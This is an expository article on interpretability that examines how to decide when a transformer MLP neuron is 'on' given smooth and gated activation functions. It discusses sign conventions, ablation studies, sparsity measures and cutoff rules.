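# Deciding when a neuron is active if its activations are rarely zero

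## What an activation is and why it is seldom exactly zero

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, often called a feed-forward layer, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, often start with the individual units of the MLP block. They record the number a unit outputs across a large body of text, look at where the number is high, and conclude that the unit is "on" for French or dates, say.

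Describing a unit as active requires a rule for when it counts as active. Older networks seemed to provide one, because many units output exactly zero on any given input and the rest could be counted as active. Units in most current models almost never output exactly zero, so this rule would count nearly every unit as active on every input.

### The neuron and what it adds

A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block, with its own input and output weights. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector $x$ at a token position, plus a constant in some models. This sum is the pre-activation. A fixed activation function turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the number the neuron passes on.

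*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which three neurons receive the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. The pre-activations of the second and third neurons are 1.57 and −3.02. The example uses the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the three activations are 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

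What happens to those numbers next matters more for the question of on and off. Each activation multiplies its neuron's output weights, which form a vector, and the block adds up the results. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the block this way (leaving out the constants):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

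Here $k_i$ is the vector of input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its output vector, $f$ is the activation function and $a_i$ is the activation. The model adds the sum to its running representation of the token. The small version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Geva and colleagues studied, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks, so it adds more than 36,000 of these scaled vectors to each token's representation. One of the vectors raises the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". If that neuron's activation is 0, the vector adds nothing to the sum. If the activation is −0.004, the model still adds the vector, but reversed and scaled to 0.4% of its length.

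### Three activation functions at four points

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the oldest of the three functions that matter here. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed GELU as a smooth relative of it, and Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU, which other papers call Swish. The formulas are

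$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) describes ReLU, GELU and SiLU as each multiplying the input by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that never falls as the input rises. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1. SiLU's gate is the logistic curve, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so every negative pre-activation gives a negative activation. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as weighting an input by its value, whereas ReLU gates it by its sign.

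The smooth curves also change direction below zero. As the pre-activation decreases from zero, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.28, as Elfwing and colleagues note, and then rises back towards zero. It therefore gives the same activation, −0.142, at pre-activations of −3 and about −0.34, so the activation alone doesn't show whether the pre-activation is far below zero or just under it.

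GELU models still produce some exact zeros, because computers store numbers to limited precision and a small enough result rounds to zero. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) includes a lemma that, in fixed-point arithmetic, GELU of the most negative number the format can hold is exactly 0. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers behave much the same. A common approximation to GELU contains the factor 1 + tanh(…), which becomes exactly 0 when the tanh rounds to −1, somewhere near a pre-activation of −5. SiLU approaches zero far more slowly. At −10 it is still about −0.00045, and in 32-bit arithmetic it should remain nonzero until the pre-activation is below about −88. So a zero in a recording from a GELU model usually means that the pre-activation was very negative, and the number of such zeros can change with the number format or the code library.

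### Gated neurons

Most current models add a further step. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried MLP blocks in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, puts one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the two. With SiLU as the function the design is called SwiGLU, and the activation of one neuron is

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

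with $g_i$ and $u_i$ as its two sets of input weights. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in many open models, among them Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

The block's output is still a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by one activation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, write out this sum for SwiGLU neuron by neuron, though they use "activation value" for the SiLU factor alone. If $u_i\cdot x$ is 0, the neuron adds nothing, however large the SiLU factor is. Apart from rounding, the activation is zero only if $u_i\cdot x$ or the SiLU input is exactly 0, and both are weighted sums of thousands of terms, which almost never equal exactly 0. Because $u_i\cdot x$ can also be negative, a gated activation can be large with either sign. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation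 Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, state that modern language models, with these gated blocks, do not show strictly zero activations.

Harm from exact zeros was not the reason researchers moved away from them. Shazeer compared the designs in models of equal size, using log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text. Plain ReLU scored 1.677, plain GELU 1.679 and SwiGLU 1.636. A gated version that used ReLU instead of SiLU, and so output exact zeros, scored 1.645. These are single training runs, but they suggest that most of the gain came from the gating and little from the smoothness. Shazeer offered no explanation for the results.

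### The reading that ReLU seemed to give for free

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) is one source of the idea that a neuron is simply on or off. The paper argued for ReLU, which it calls the "rectifier", partly because it gives "real zeros", whereas earlier methods for making networks sparse left small nonzero values. In the trained image networks, the average share of zeros in the hidden layers was 83.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 68.0% and 73.8% on three other datasets. On a text task, predicting the star rating of restaurant reviews, a three-layer ReLU network had 53.9% zeros, while the same network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, had 0.0%. Some of the ReLU networks' sparsity came from a penalty on activation size added during training.

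They described such a network as one in which each input selects a subset of active neurons and the computation is linear on that subset. "Active" has an exact meaning here, because removing every neuron that is at zero leaves the output for that input unchanged. Deciding which neurons are active therefore requires no cutoff or test.

That reading is weaker than it looks, though. The same paper reports that about half of the hidden units output zero right after random initialisation, so the other half are non-zero in a network that has learned nothing. Under ReLU, a zero shows that the neuron contributes nothing on this input, but a non-zero value shows only that a weighted sum came out positive, which happens about half the time in an untrained neuron.

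Smooth activation functions rarely output exactly zero. Glorot and colleagues tested one, softplus, defined as log(1 + e^z), and noted that it loses the exact sparsity of the rectifier. Without pre-training, it also had higher error than the rectifier on all four image datasets. In a SiLU model without gating, every neuron adds some multiple of its output vector on practically every token, and the sign of the pre-activation no longer shows which neurons contribute. A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 adds −0.269 times its output vector, while one at +0.4 adds 0.239 times its own. If the two vectors are equally long, the neuron that would be counted as inactive by sign contributes slightly more.

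Small activations can sometimes be treated as zeros, but not always. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama 2, which uses SiLU, most neurons add so little on a given token that leaving them out barely matters. *On representation and sparsity*, a blog post from a Princeton research group, argues that small values can still carry information in autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Values that a penalty has pushed close to zero still differ from one another, and a later layer flexible enough to distinguish them can recover what they encode. The same would be true if the penalty had gathered the values around π instead of zero. One therefore has to measure whether a particular model uses its small values.

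### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers call a unit dense if it is non-zero on most inputs, and they call a representation dense, or distributed, if it spreads a single concept over many units. These conditions are easy to confuse, but one can hold without the other, as an invented example with four neurons and a hundred different tokens shows.

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Neuron R |
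|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" | −0.08 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "invoice" | −0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| each of 97 others | small, never 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A is non-zero on all hundred tokens, yet the concept "blue" can be read from that neuron alone. P, Q and R are each zero on 98 of the hundred tokens, but none of them identifies a concept by itself. When P is 1, the concept could be "blue" or "invoice", and only P and Q together identify "blue". Glorot and colleagues called this second arrangement "distributed but sparse" and considered it an advantage, because combinations of a few active units can distinguish many more inputs than single units can.

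This difference determines whether a cutoff helps. If neuron A counts as active only above 1, it is no longer dense, but no cutoff on P will separate "blue" from "invoice".

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, even if no single neuron stands for it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that intervening on a feature change the behaviour associated with the concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually describes a feature as a direction in the space of activations, but acknowledges that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, as P does, and monosemantic if it responds to one.

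One hypothesis for why so many neurons are polysemantic is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. P, Q and R hold three features in three neurons, and a change of axes would separate the features perfectly. If they held a fourth independent feature, no change of axes could separate all four, and the features would be in superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when they were rare. This overlap causes interference, where a feature that is present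 makes others look faintly present too. Interference is another source of small non-zero values, separate from the tail of the activation function, and ReLU by itself does not remove it.

### What licenses the statement "this unit is on"?

Barez and colleagues describe what an easily readable neuron would look like. Its activation is large and positive whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. This description is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large the activation must be for "blue" or how close to zero it must be for other tokens.

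"This unit is on" can mean that the unit adds something to the block's output, or that what it adds changes the model's prediction, or that some property is present in the text. An exact zero rules out the first claim, and the second along with it. It does not rule out the third: neuron R is at 0 on "blue", and the model represents "blue" all the same, through P and Q. A non-zero SiLU activation establishes the first claim and neither of the others. Getting from there to a justified statement takes several steps:

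1. Choose which number to read (a gated neuron offers more than one) and settle what its sign means.
2. Set a cutoff, then replace the values below it with zero or an average, which is called ablation, and measure how far the model's output moves.
3. Read the texts behind small and middling values as well as the largest ones, to find out whether the unit responds to the same thing all the way up.
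4. If no cutoff on neurons will do, turn to units that do reach exact zero. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of mostly zero units, supplies them from outside. Some models have neurons of their own that are often zero.
5. Decide when a non-zero value in one of these new units should count, because an exact zero on one side does not settle what the other side means.
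6. Compare the new units with plain neurons under a cutoff, on the same task, to see whether the extra machinery was worth having.

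## Choosing which number to read, and its sign

Tools that record a model's internals can save several numbers for one neuron on one token, and one can be large while another is close to zero. A neuron without gating has a pre-activation and an activation. For a gated neuron, let $p=g\cdot x$ be the weighted sum that passes through SiLU and $q=u\cdot x$ the one that doesn't. Papers call $p$ the gate pre-activation and $q$ the "up" or "in" value. The gate value is $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$, and the activation is $a=\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,q$. The neuron's output vector is $v$.

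| Number | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ($p$ or $q$) | How well the input matches one set of weights, including how badly it fails to match | What the neuron adds to the output |
| Gate value, $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$ | The factor that multiplies $q$ | The sign and size of the contribution, which also depend on $q$ |
| Activation, $a$ | The multiple of $v$ that the neuron adds | The length of $v$, and which $p$ and $q$ produced $a$ |
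| Size of the output, $\lvert a\rvert\,\lVert v\rVert$ | How much the neuron adds, on a scale that neurons in one block share | The direction of the addition, and whether later layers use it |

The activation is the usual choice, but it is a poor number for comparing two gated neurons. If every entry of $u$ is doubled and every entry of $v$ is halved, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the neuron's activations double. The size of its output vector stays the same, so that size is a natural choice for a cutoff that must apply to many neurons. However, it has no sign, and the sign matters a good deal in a gated neuron.

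### Activations for probes, pre-activations for plots

The right number also depends on the task. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used two different numbers in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal numbers, and restricted each probe to a few neurons. They looked for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which have ungated GELU neurons.

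Their probes used the values after GELU. A linear map takes these values to the model's running representation, so the rest of the model can also use a weighted sum of them. The same isn't true of a weighted sum of pre-activations, because GELU changes each pre-activation separately before the model adds the results.

For histograms of single neurons, though, Gurnee and colleagues often plotted the values before GELU, to show the negative range and avoid "an enormous spike around zero". Pre-activations of −3, −4 and −6 are clearly separate in a histogram, but GELU turns them into activations of about −0.004, −0.0001 and 0, which all fall into the same bar.

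Such a plot can mislead in the other direction. The distance from −6 to −3 looks the same as the distance from 0 to 3, but the activation changes by only 0.004 over the first interval, compared with about 3 over the second. A separate bump far on the negative side shows that the neuron's weights distinguish some group of inputs, but that difference may not reach the rest of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues treated GELU as essentially a ReLU in much of their reasoning. They speculated that the dip below zero, where the curve is close to a quadratic, might let a model compute something a ReLU could not, and they invited others to find cases. Later work on negative values looked for such cases, mostly in gated neurons.

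### One gated neuron, four sign combinations

Take a neuron with a gate pre-activation of either 2 or −1 and an up value of either 3 or −3.

| Gate pre-activation $p$ | Up value $q$ | Gate value | Activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.762 | 5.28 | adds $v$ strongly |
| 2 | −3 | 1.762 | −5.28 | subtracts $v$ strongly |
| −1 | 3 | −0.269 | −0.81 | subtracts $v$ weakly |
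| −1 | −3 | −0.269 | 0.81 | adds $v$ weakly |

A positive activation can therefore occur either when the input matches both sets of weights or when it matches neither. Someone who records only the activation cannot tell these cases apart by its sign, so a collection of texts with positive activations may include both.

Very large activations mostly have a positive gate pre-activation. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate pre-activation would need an up value of about −19 to reach an activation of 5.28. An activation of 0.81 could easily occur with a gate pre-activation of either sign.

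The sign of the activation is also partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. After the flip, the activation of 5.28 becomes −5.28 and the output vector becomes $-v$, so their product stays the same. "This neuron is negative on French text" therefore means little until one knows which way $v$ points. The sign of the gate pre-activation is not a matter of convention, because SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

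Gerstner and Schütze studied 12 models with gated neurons, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. For every neuron they measured the cosine similarity between its weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the early-middle layers of all 12 models, they found a common type they call a conditional enrichment neuron, in which $u$ and $v$ point in similar directions and $g$ is roughly perpendicular to both. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they also read, and more than four fifths of those are conditional enrichment neurons.

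In their example, $u$ and $v$ both stand for the word "review" as the next token, and $g$ stands for "a verb comes next". With the numbers above, the neuron does the following:

- If a verb is likely and "review" is present in the input ($p=2$, $q=3$), it adds more "review".
- If a verb is likely and the input points away from "review" ($p=2$, $q=-3$), it pushes the representation further away.
- If there is a mild indication against a verb ($p=-1$), both effects reverse and shrink, so the neuron slightly weakens a "review" that is present.

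The large negative activation here intervenes as strongly as the large positive one, but with the opposite content, so it is hardly an "off" state.

Gerstner and Schütze also found that $g$ and $u$ are close to perpendicular in most neurons, even where both seem to concern the same concept. They call this double checking. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), so both can serve as partial tests for whatever (1, 1) represents. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), both sums would be positive on half of the plane. With two perpendicular vectors, both are positive on only a quarter of it, so the neuron picks out its concept more precisely. Activations are also positive in the opposite quarter, where both sums are negative, but the gate keeps them small.

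### A neuron for “again”

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that treats the four combinations separately. They ran the language model OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens of text and counted how often each combination occurred for each neuron. Within each combination, they also stored the 16 most extreme examples of the gate pre-activation, the gate value, the up value and the activation. Older tools list only the highest activations overall, and perhaps the lowest.

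The main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its output vector is close to the direction that makes the model predict "again", while its input vectors, $g$ and $u$, both point roughly the opposite way. Because $g$ and $u$ are so similar, $p$ and $q$ should usually have the same sign and the activation should usually be positive, but the recordings contradict this.

| $p$ | $q$ | Activation | Share of tokens | What the strongest examples have in common |
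|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | up to 3.48 | part of the remaining 15% | nothing obvious ("door", the end of "volcanoes") |
| + | − | down to −5.12 | 67.7% | the next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | negative | part of the remaining 15% | nothing obvious |
| − | − | up to 1.58 | 17.3% | "again" is a likely next token, as after "once" |

The examples that match the output vector are in the last row. On "once", the model already ranks "again" highly before this neuron acts. That makes both weighted sums negative, and their product after SiLU is a small positive number, so the neuron adds to "again". A list of the highest activations would not contain these cases, because their activations reach only 1.58, while those of the unreadable examples in the first row reach 3.48.

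The same neuron illustrates the sign convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe it with $-v$ closest to "again" and negative activations in the examples on "once". Flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ would put $v$ closest to "again" and make those activations positive. Anyone comparing sign statistics from two tools should first check whether one of them has flipped the weights.

This is one neuron, which they chose from the last layers because its output weights were easy to read, and they acknowledge that such choices could be criticized as cherry-picking. Their account of what it does is based on its weights and on example texts, neither of which shows that the model would predict "again" less well without the small negative gate values.

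### Removing the negative values

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026), Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) did remove negative values, from a larger group of neurons and in several models. They studied what they call Wasserstein neurons, and how they chose these neurons affects what the result means.

They ran ordinary text (the test portion of WikiText-2) through the model and collected, for each neuron, the weighted sums that go into the activation function (the gate pre-activations in gated models). They rescaled each neuron's sums to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a standard bell curve. This distance is, roughly, how far the values would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. They selected the neurons with the largest distance in each layer, usually the top 1%.

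Neurons with a large distance also give very different pre-activations to inputs that are close to each other. Kong and colleagues measured this separately by drawing random pairs of inputs and dividing the difference in a neuron's output by the difference in its input. When they selected neurons by this ratio instead of by distance, the main result was qualitatively the same.

The intervention changes only the negative pre-activations $p$ of the selected neurons, replacing them with 0, so for negative inputs these neurons act like ReLU neurons. In a gated neuron, the activation becomes 0 whenever the gate pre-activation is negative. A large negative activation that comes from a positive gate and a negative up value doesn't change. In the worked example, the two activations of ±0.81 become 0 and the two of ±5.28 stay the same. The experiment therefore removes activations with negative gates,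 whatever their sign, so it would be wrong to say that it removes "negative activations".

Kong and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. Clamping 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen, doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a far smaller effect.

Any damage to a model might hurt its grammar, so they added a second control. They clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distance, and kept adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the top 1%. That took roughly 35% of the neurons in each layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

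They then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP (67 groups of 1,000 pairs) and TSE (about 350,000 pairs). Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Only the clamp on the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops in accuracy, and these were larger in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen. In Llama, the extra errors in predicting text occurred on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

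On eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, the pattern in Llama was reversed. Clamping the 40% of neurons with the smallest distance raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, while clamping the top 1% raised it by about 4. The one exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. There, clamping the 40% raised the error rate by 2 points and clamping the top 1% raised it by 5. The reversal is good evidence that the top 1% do something particular with their negative values, since a simple loss of quality would have hurt both kinds of test in similar proportion.

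The early layers mattered most. When Kong and colleagues clamped the top 1% in only the first four of Llama's 32 layers, errors rose by 20% on negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negation or something like it nearby. Clamping more layers increased the errors further.

They also looked inside one neuron of Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model. They formed 1,000 pairs of tokens from WikiText-2 and picked the ten pairs that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but by different amounts. This difference can matter with GELU. For hypothetical pre-activations of −1 and −4, GELU outputs −0.159 and −0.0001, whereas ReLU would output 0 for both. The mildly negative value therefore contributes more to the output than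 the strongly negative one, which contributes almost nothing.

In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of neurons at successive points in training. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' distributions moved away from the bell curve, and neither control group showed this trend. This result makes it less likely that the negative values are just a by-product of GELU's design, which was meant to ease training.

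This result may not extend to most other neurons. Kong and colleagues chose the top 1% of neurons in each layer, about 143 of the 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B, for their unusual distributions. In GELU and SiLU models, the unusual part lies mainly on the negative side, so one would expect negative values to matter in this group. The random control is a better guide to a neuron picked at random, and the clamp had little effect there.

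But the effect was small when only 1% of neurons were clamped. The second control clamped about 5,700 neurons per layer in Llama, the ones with the most ordinary distributions, and the model got clearly worse at general tasks. Each negative gate in an ordinary neuron contributes very little, but the model needs their combined contribution. A researcher studying a single neuron may often be able to neglect negative gates, but someone who sets them to zero across a whole model cannot assume that the errors stay small.

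Some of the damage could also come from using 0 as the replacement value. If a neuron's gate is negative on most tokens, the neuron adds a fairly steady amount almost all the time, and setting its activation to 0 removes that amount along with any information in its variations. Losing the steady amount probably doesn't explain all of the damage, given the contrast between grammar and the other tests, but the perplexity figures alone wouldn't be enough to tell.

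### Splitting a neuron into two units

If a neuron's large positive and large negative activations mean different things, a simple remedy is to count it as two units. One has the value $a$ when $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise, with output vector $v$. The other has the value $-a$ when $a$ is negative and 0 otherwise, with output vector $-v$. Flipping the signs of $u$ and $v$ only swaps the two units, so the split does not depend on which signs the stored weights happen to have.

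Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, adopt the practice of splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit. They do this to compare neurons with transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active units. A block of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and so gives 20,480 units. At least half of these are exactly zero on every token, because an activation can't be both positive and negative. A zero in the positive unit means only that the activation was not positive, and it could be −5.28.

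A unit is easier to interpret if a single direction in the input controls it, and a gated neuron has two input vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activations each half of the neuron nevertheless has roughly one. Their argument starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest:

$$\nabla_x a=\mathrm{SiLU}'(p)\,q\,g+\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,u$$

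When $p$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$ is close to $p$ and its slope is close to 1, which leaves

$$\nabla_x a\approx q\,g+p\,u$$

This is approximately $p\,(u+g)$ when $q \approx p$, and $p\,(u-g)$ when $q \approx -p$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call $u+g$ and $u-g$ the neuron's effective encoders, one for each sign of the activation. For the negative unit, $a$ falls as the unit's value rises, so its value increases along $g-u$.

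The same thing follows from a piece of school algebra. Where SiLU is close to the identity, the activation is close to $pq$, and

$$pq=\tfrac14\big[(p+q)^2-(p-q)^2\big]$$

Since $p+q=(g+u)\cdot x$ and $p-q=(g-u)\cdot x$, the activation is positive when the input lies more along $g+u$ and negative when it lies more along $g-u$. In the double-checking example, where $g$ and $u$ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), $g+u$ is (1, 1), the concept both were testing for.

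The result requires a large positive gate pre-activation and an up value of comparable size. The worked example, with $p=2$ and $q=3$, comes close to meeting both conditions. Its exact gradient is $3.27\,g+1.76\,u$, which is about 17 degrees away from $g+u$ if $g$ and $u$ are perpendicular and equally long. If $q$ is 10 instead, the gradient is mostly $g$, and the angle grows to about 36 degrees.

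The description fails completely when the gate is negative. At $p=-1$ and $q=-3$ the activation is 0.81, so the example belongs to the positive unit. But the input's dot product with $g+u$ is −4, so the effective encoder would predict that this unit is off. The activation also rises as the input moves further in the direction opposite to $g+u$.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the approximation on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that it roughly matched the average direction at high activations. They report that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, and that negative gates are uncommon in most neurons. They characterised only sparse, high-magnitude activations, but say informal checks suggest that low ones can be just as interpretable.

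The split therefore works best at the ends of a neuron's range. For small values, it helps to keep the sign of the gate too, as GLUScope does. If the "again" neuron were split only by the sign of its activation, the examples on "once" would be in the same unit as those on "door" and "volcanoes" and would rank below them.

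## Setting a cutoff and testing it against the model's output

After choosing which number to read, a researcher has a long list of values for every token, almost none of them zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that in a language model with both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons, about 86% of the squared-ReLU values were exactly zero, compared with about one in 85 million of the SwiGLU values. A researcher can describe such a list by measuring how uneven the values are, or by choosing a cutoff and counting the values above it.

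Suppose an MLP block has eight neurons, and on some token their output sizes (the lengths of the vectors they add) are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Calling the first two neurons on and the last three off seems natural, but the ones at 0.5 and 0.3 could be called either.

### Measures that need no cutoff

Signal-processing researchers have many formulas for how far a list of numbers concentrates in a few large entries. Three common ones are the Hoyer measure, the Gini index and kurtosis. For $N$ sizes $c_1,\dots,c_N$, with $c_{(1)}\le\dots\le c_{(N)}$ as the same sizes in ascending order, they are

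$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt N-\sum_i c_i\big/\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt N-1},\qquad \text{Gini}=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_i c_i}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N},\qquad \kappa_4=\frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\big(\sum_i c_i^2\big)^2}$$

The Hoyer measure is 0 if all sizes are equal and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. In the example, the sizes add up to 7.25 and the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.52, so the Hoyer value is (2.83 − 1.61)/1.83, or about 0.67. The Gini index is 0.66 and the kurtosis 0.65.

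This agreement is a coincidence. If some of 100 neurons have size 1 and the rest have size 0, the three measures differ widely:

| Neurons at 1 | Gini | Hoyer | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, ran a similar test with random zeros and ones, and found that kurtosis hardly changes until the list is already very sparse. They also checked 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from work on wealth inequality. Moving part of a large value to a smaller one, or adding the same amount to every value, should lower sparsity. Making one value enormous, or adding a zero to the list, should raise it. Multiplying every value by the same number, or duplicating the whole list, should not change it. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure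 fails only the duplication criterion, and kurtosis meets three of the six.

Duplication matters when someone compares blocks of different widths. If the eight neurons become sixteen, with each size appearing twice as often, the Gini index stays at 0.66, but the Hoyer value falls to 0.58 and the kurtosis halves to 0.33. The change in the Hoyer value is mostly a problem in small examples, because duplication changes it by less than 1% in a block with thousands of neurons.

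None of these measures identifies which neurons are active. A Hoyer value of 0.67 is compatible with counting two, three or four neurons as active. All three measures also ignore scale. If every size in the example were a thousand times smaller, the values would be the same, although the block would add almost nothing to the model's representation. The measures are useful for comparing two blocks or following one block through training, but saying whether a particular neuron is active on a particular token requires a cutoff.

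The number of values below a cutoff meets only one of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria. They call the choice of cutoff "crucial" and consider it undesirable that the count depends on this choice.

### Rules for choosing the cutoff

Researchers have used several rules, which give different answers even for eight neurons.

| Rule | A neuron is on if | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | its size exceeds a stated number | two neurons above 1, four above 0.25 |
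| Quantile | its size exceeds a value that a stated share of recorded sizes fall below | depends on the recordings |
| Top-k | it is among the $k$ largest on this token | for $k=3$, the neurons at 4, 2 and 0.5 |
| Top-p | it belongs to the smallest group that holds a share $p$ of the total size | two neurons for $p=0.8$, four for $p=0.9$ |
| Max-p | its size is at least a share $p$ of the largest | three neurons for $p=0.1$ |

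A top-p count can be sensitive to the chosen share. The two largest sizes add up to 6, which is more than 80% of the 7.25 total, so an 80% share takes two neurons. A 90% share requires 6.525, and the three largest sizes add up to only 6.5, so the rule has to include a fourth neuron.

Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, set the cutoff at a quantile. They run a model on 64 short pieces of web text, record the absolute values of its activations, and choose the cutoff below which the desired share of them falls. With a target of 70%, about 70% of the values count as "off". Because the researchers choose this percentage, it would be about the same for a network with random weights. It is informative about the model only if the model still works with those values removed.

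Top-k and top-p have a different weakness, which is that a neuron's status depends on the other neurons. If the largest output in the example were 400 instead of 4, that neuron alone would hold more than 99% of the total size. Top-p with $p=0.9$ would then keep only that neuron, and the one at 2 would change from on to off even though its output was the same. Language models do contain such outliers, called massive activations, and Szatkowski and colleagues think they explain some unusually high sparsity readings in the gate values of Gemma 3 27B. If an outlier is large enough, the smallest values can be lost to rounding, so a few neurons count as zero even at $p=1$.

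A relative rule may be fine for a statement about a block on one token, but a claim like "this neuron is on for French text" requires a cutoff that stays the same across tokens.

### Small outputs can add up

All of these rules treat a small output as unimportant. Whether that is safe depends on the directions of the output vectors as well as their lengths.

Suppose we drop the six smallest neurons in the example and keep those at 4 and 2, whose output vectors are at right angles. The relative error is the length of the missing part of the output divided by the length of the full output.

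- If all eight vectors are at right angles to one another, the missing part has length 0.63 and the full output has length 4.52. The error is about 0.14.
- If the six small vectors point the same way, at right angles to the two large ones, their lengths add up to 1.25. The error is about 0.27.
- If the vector of length 0.5 points one way and those of 0.3 and 0.2 point the opposite way, they cancel. If the two vectors of 0.1 cancel as well, only 0.05 is missing and the error is about 0.01.

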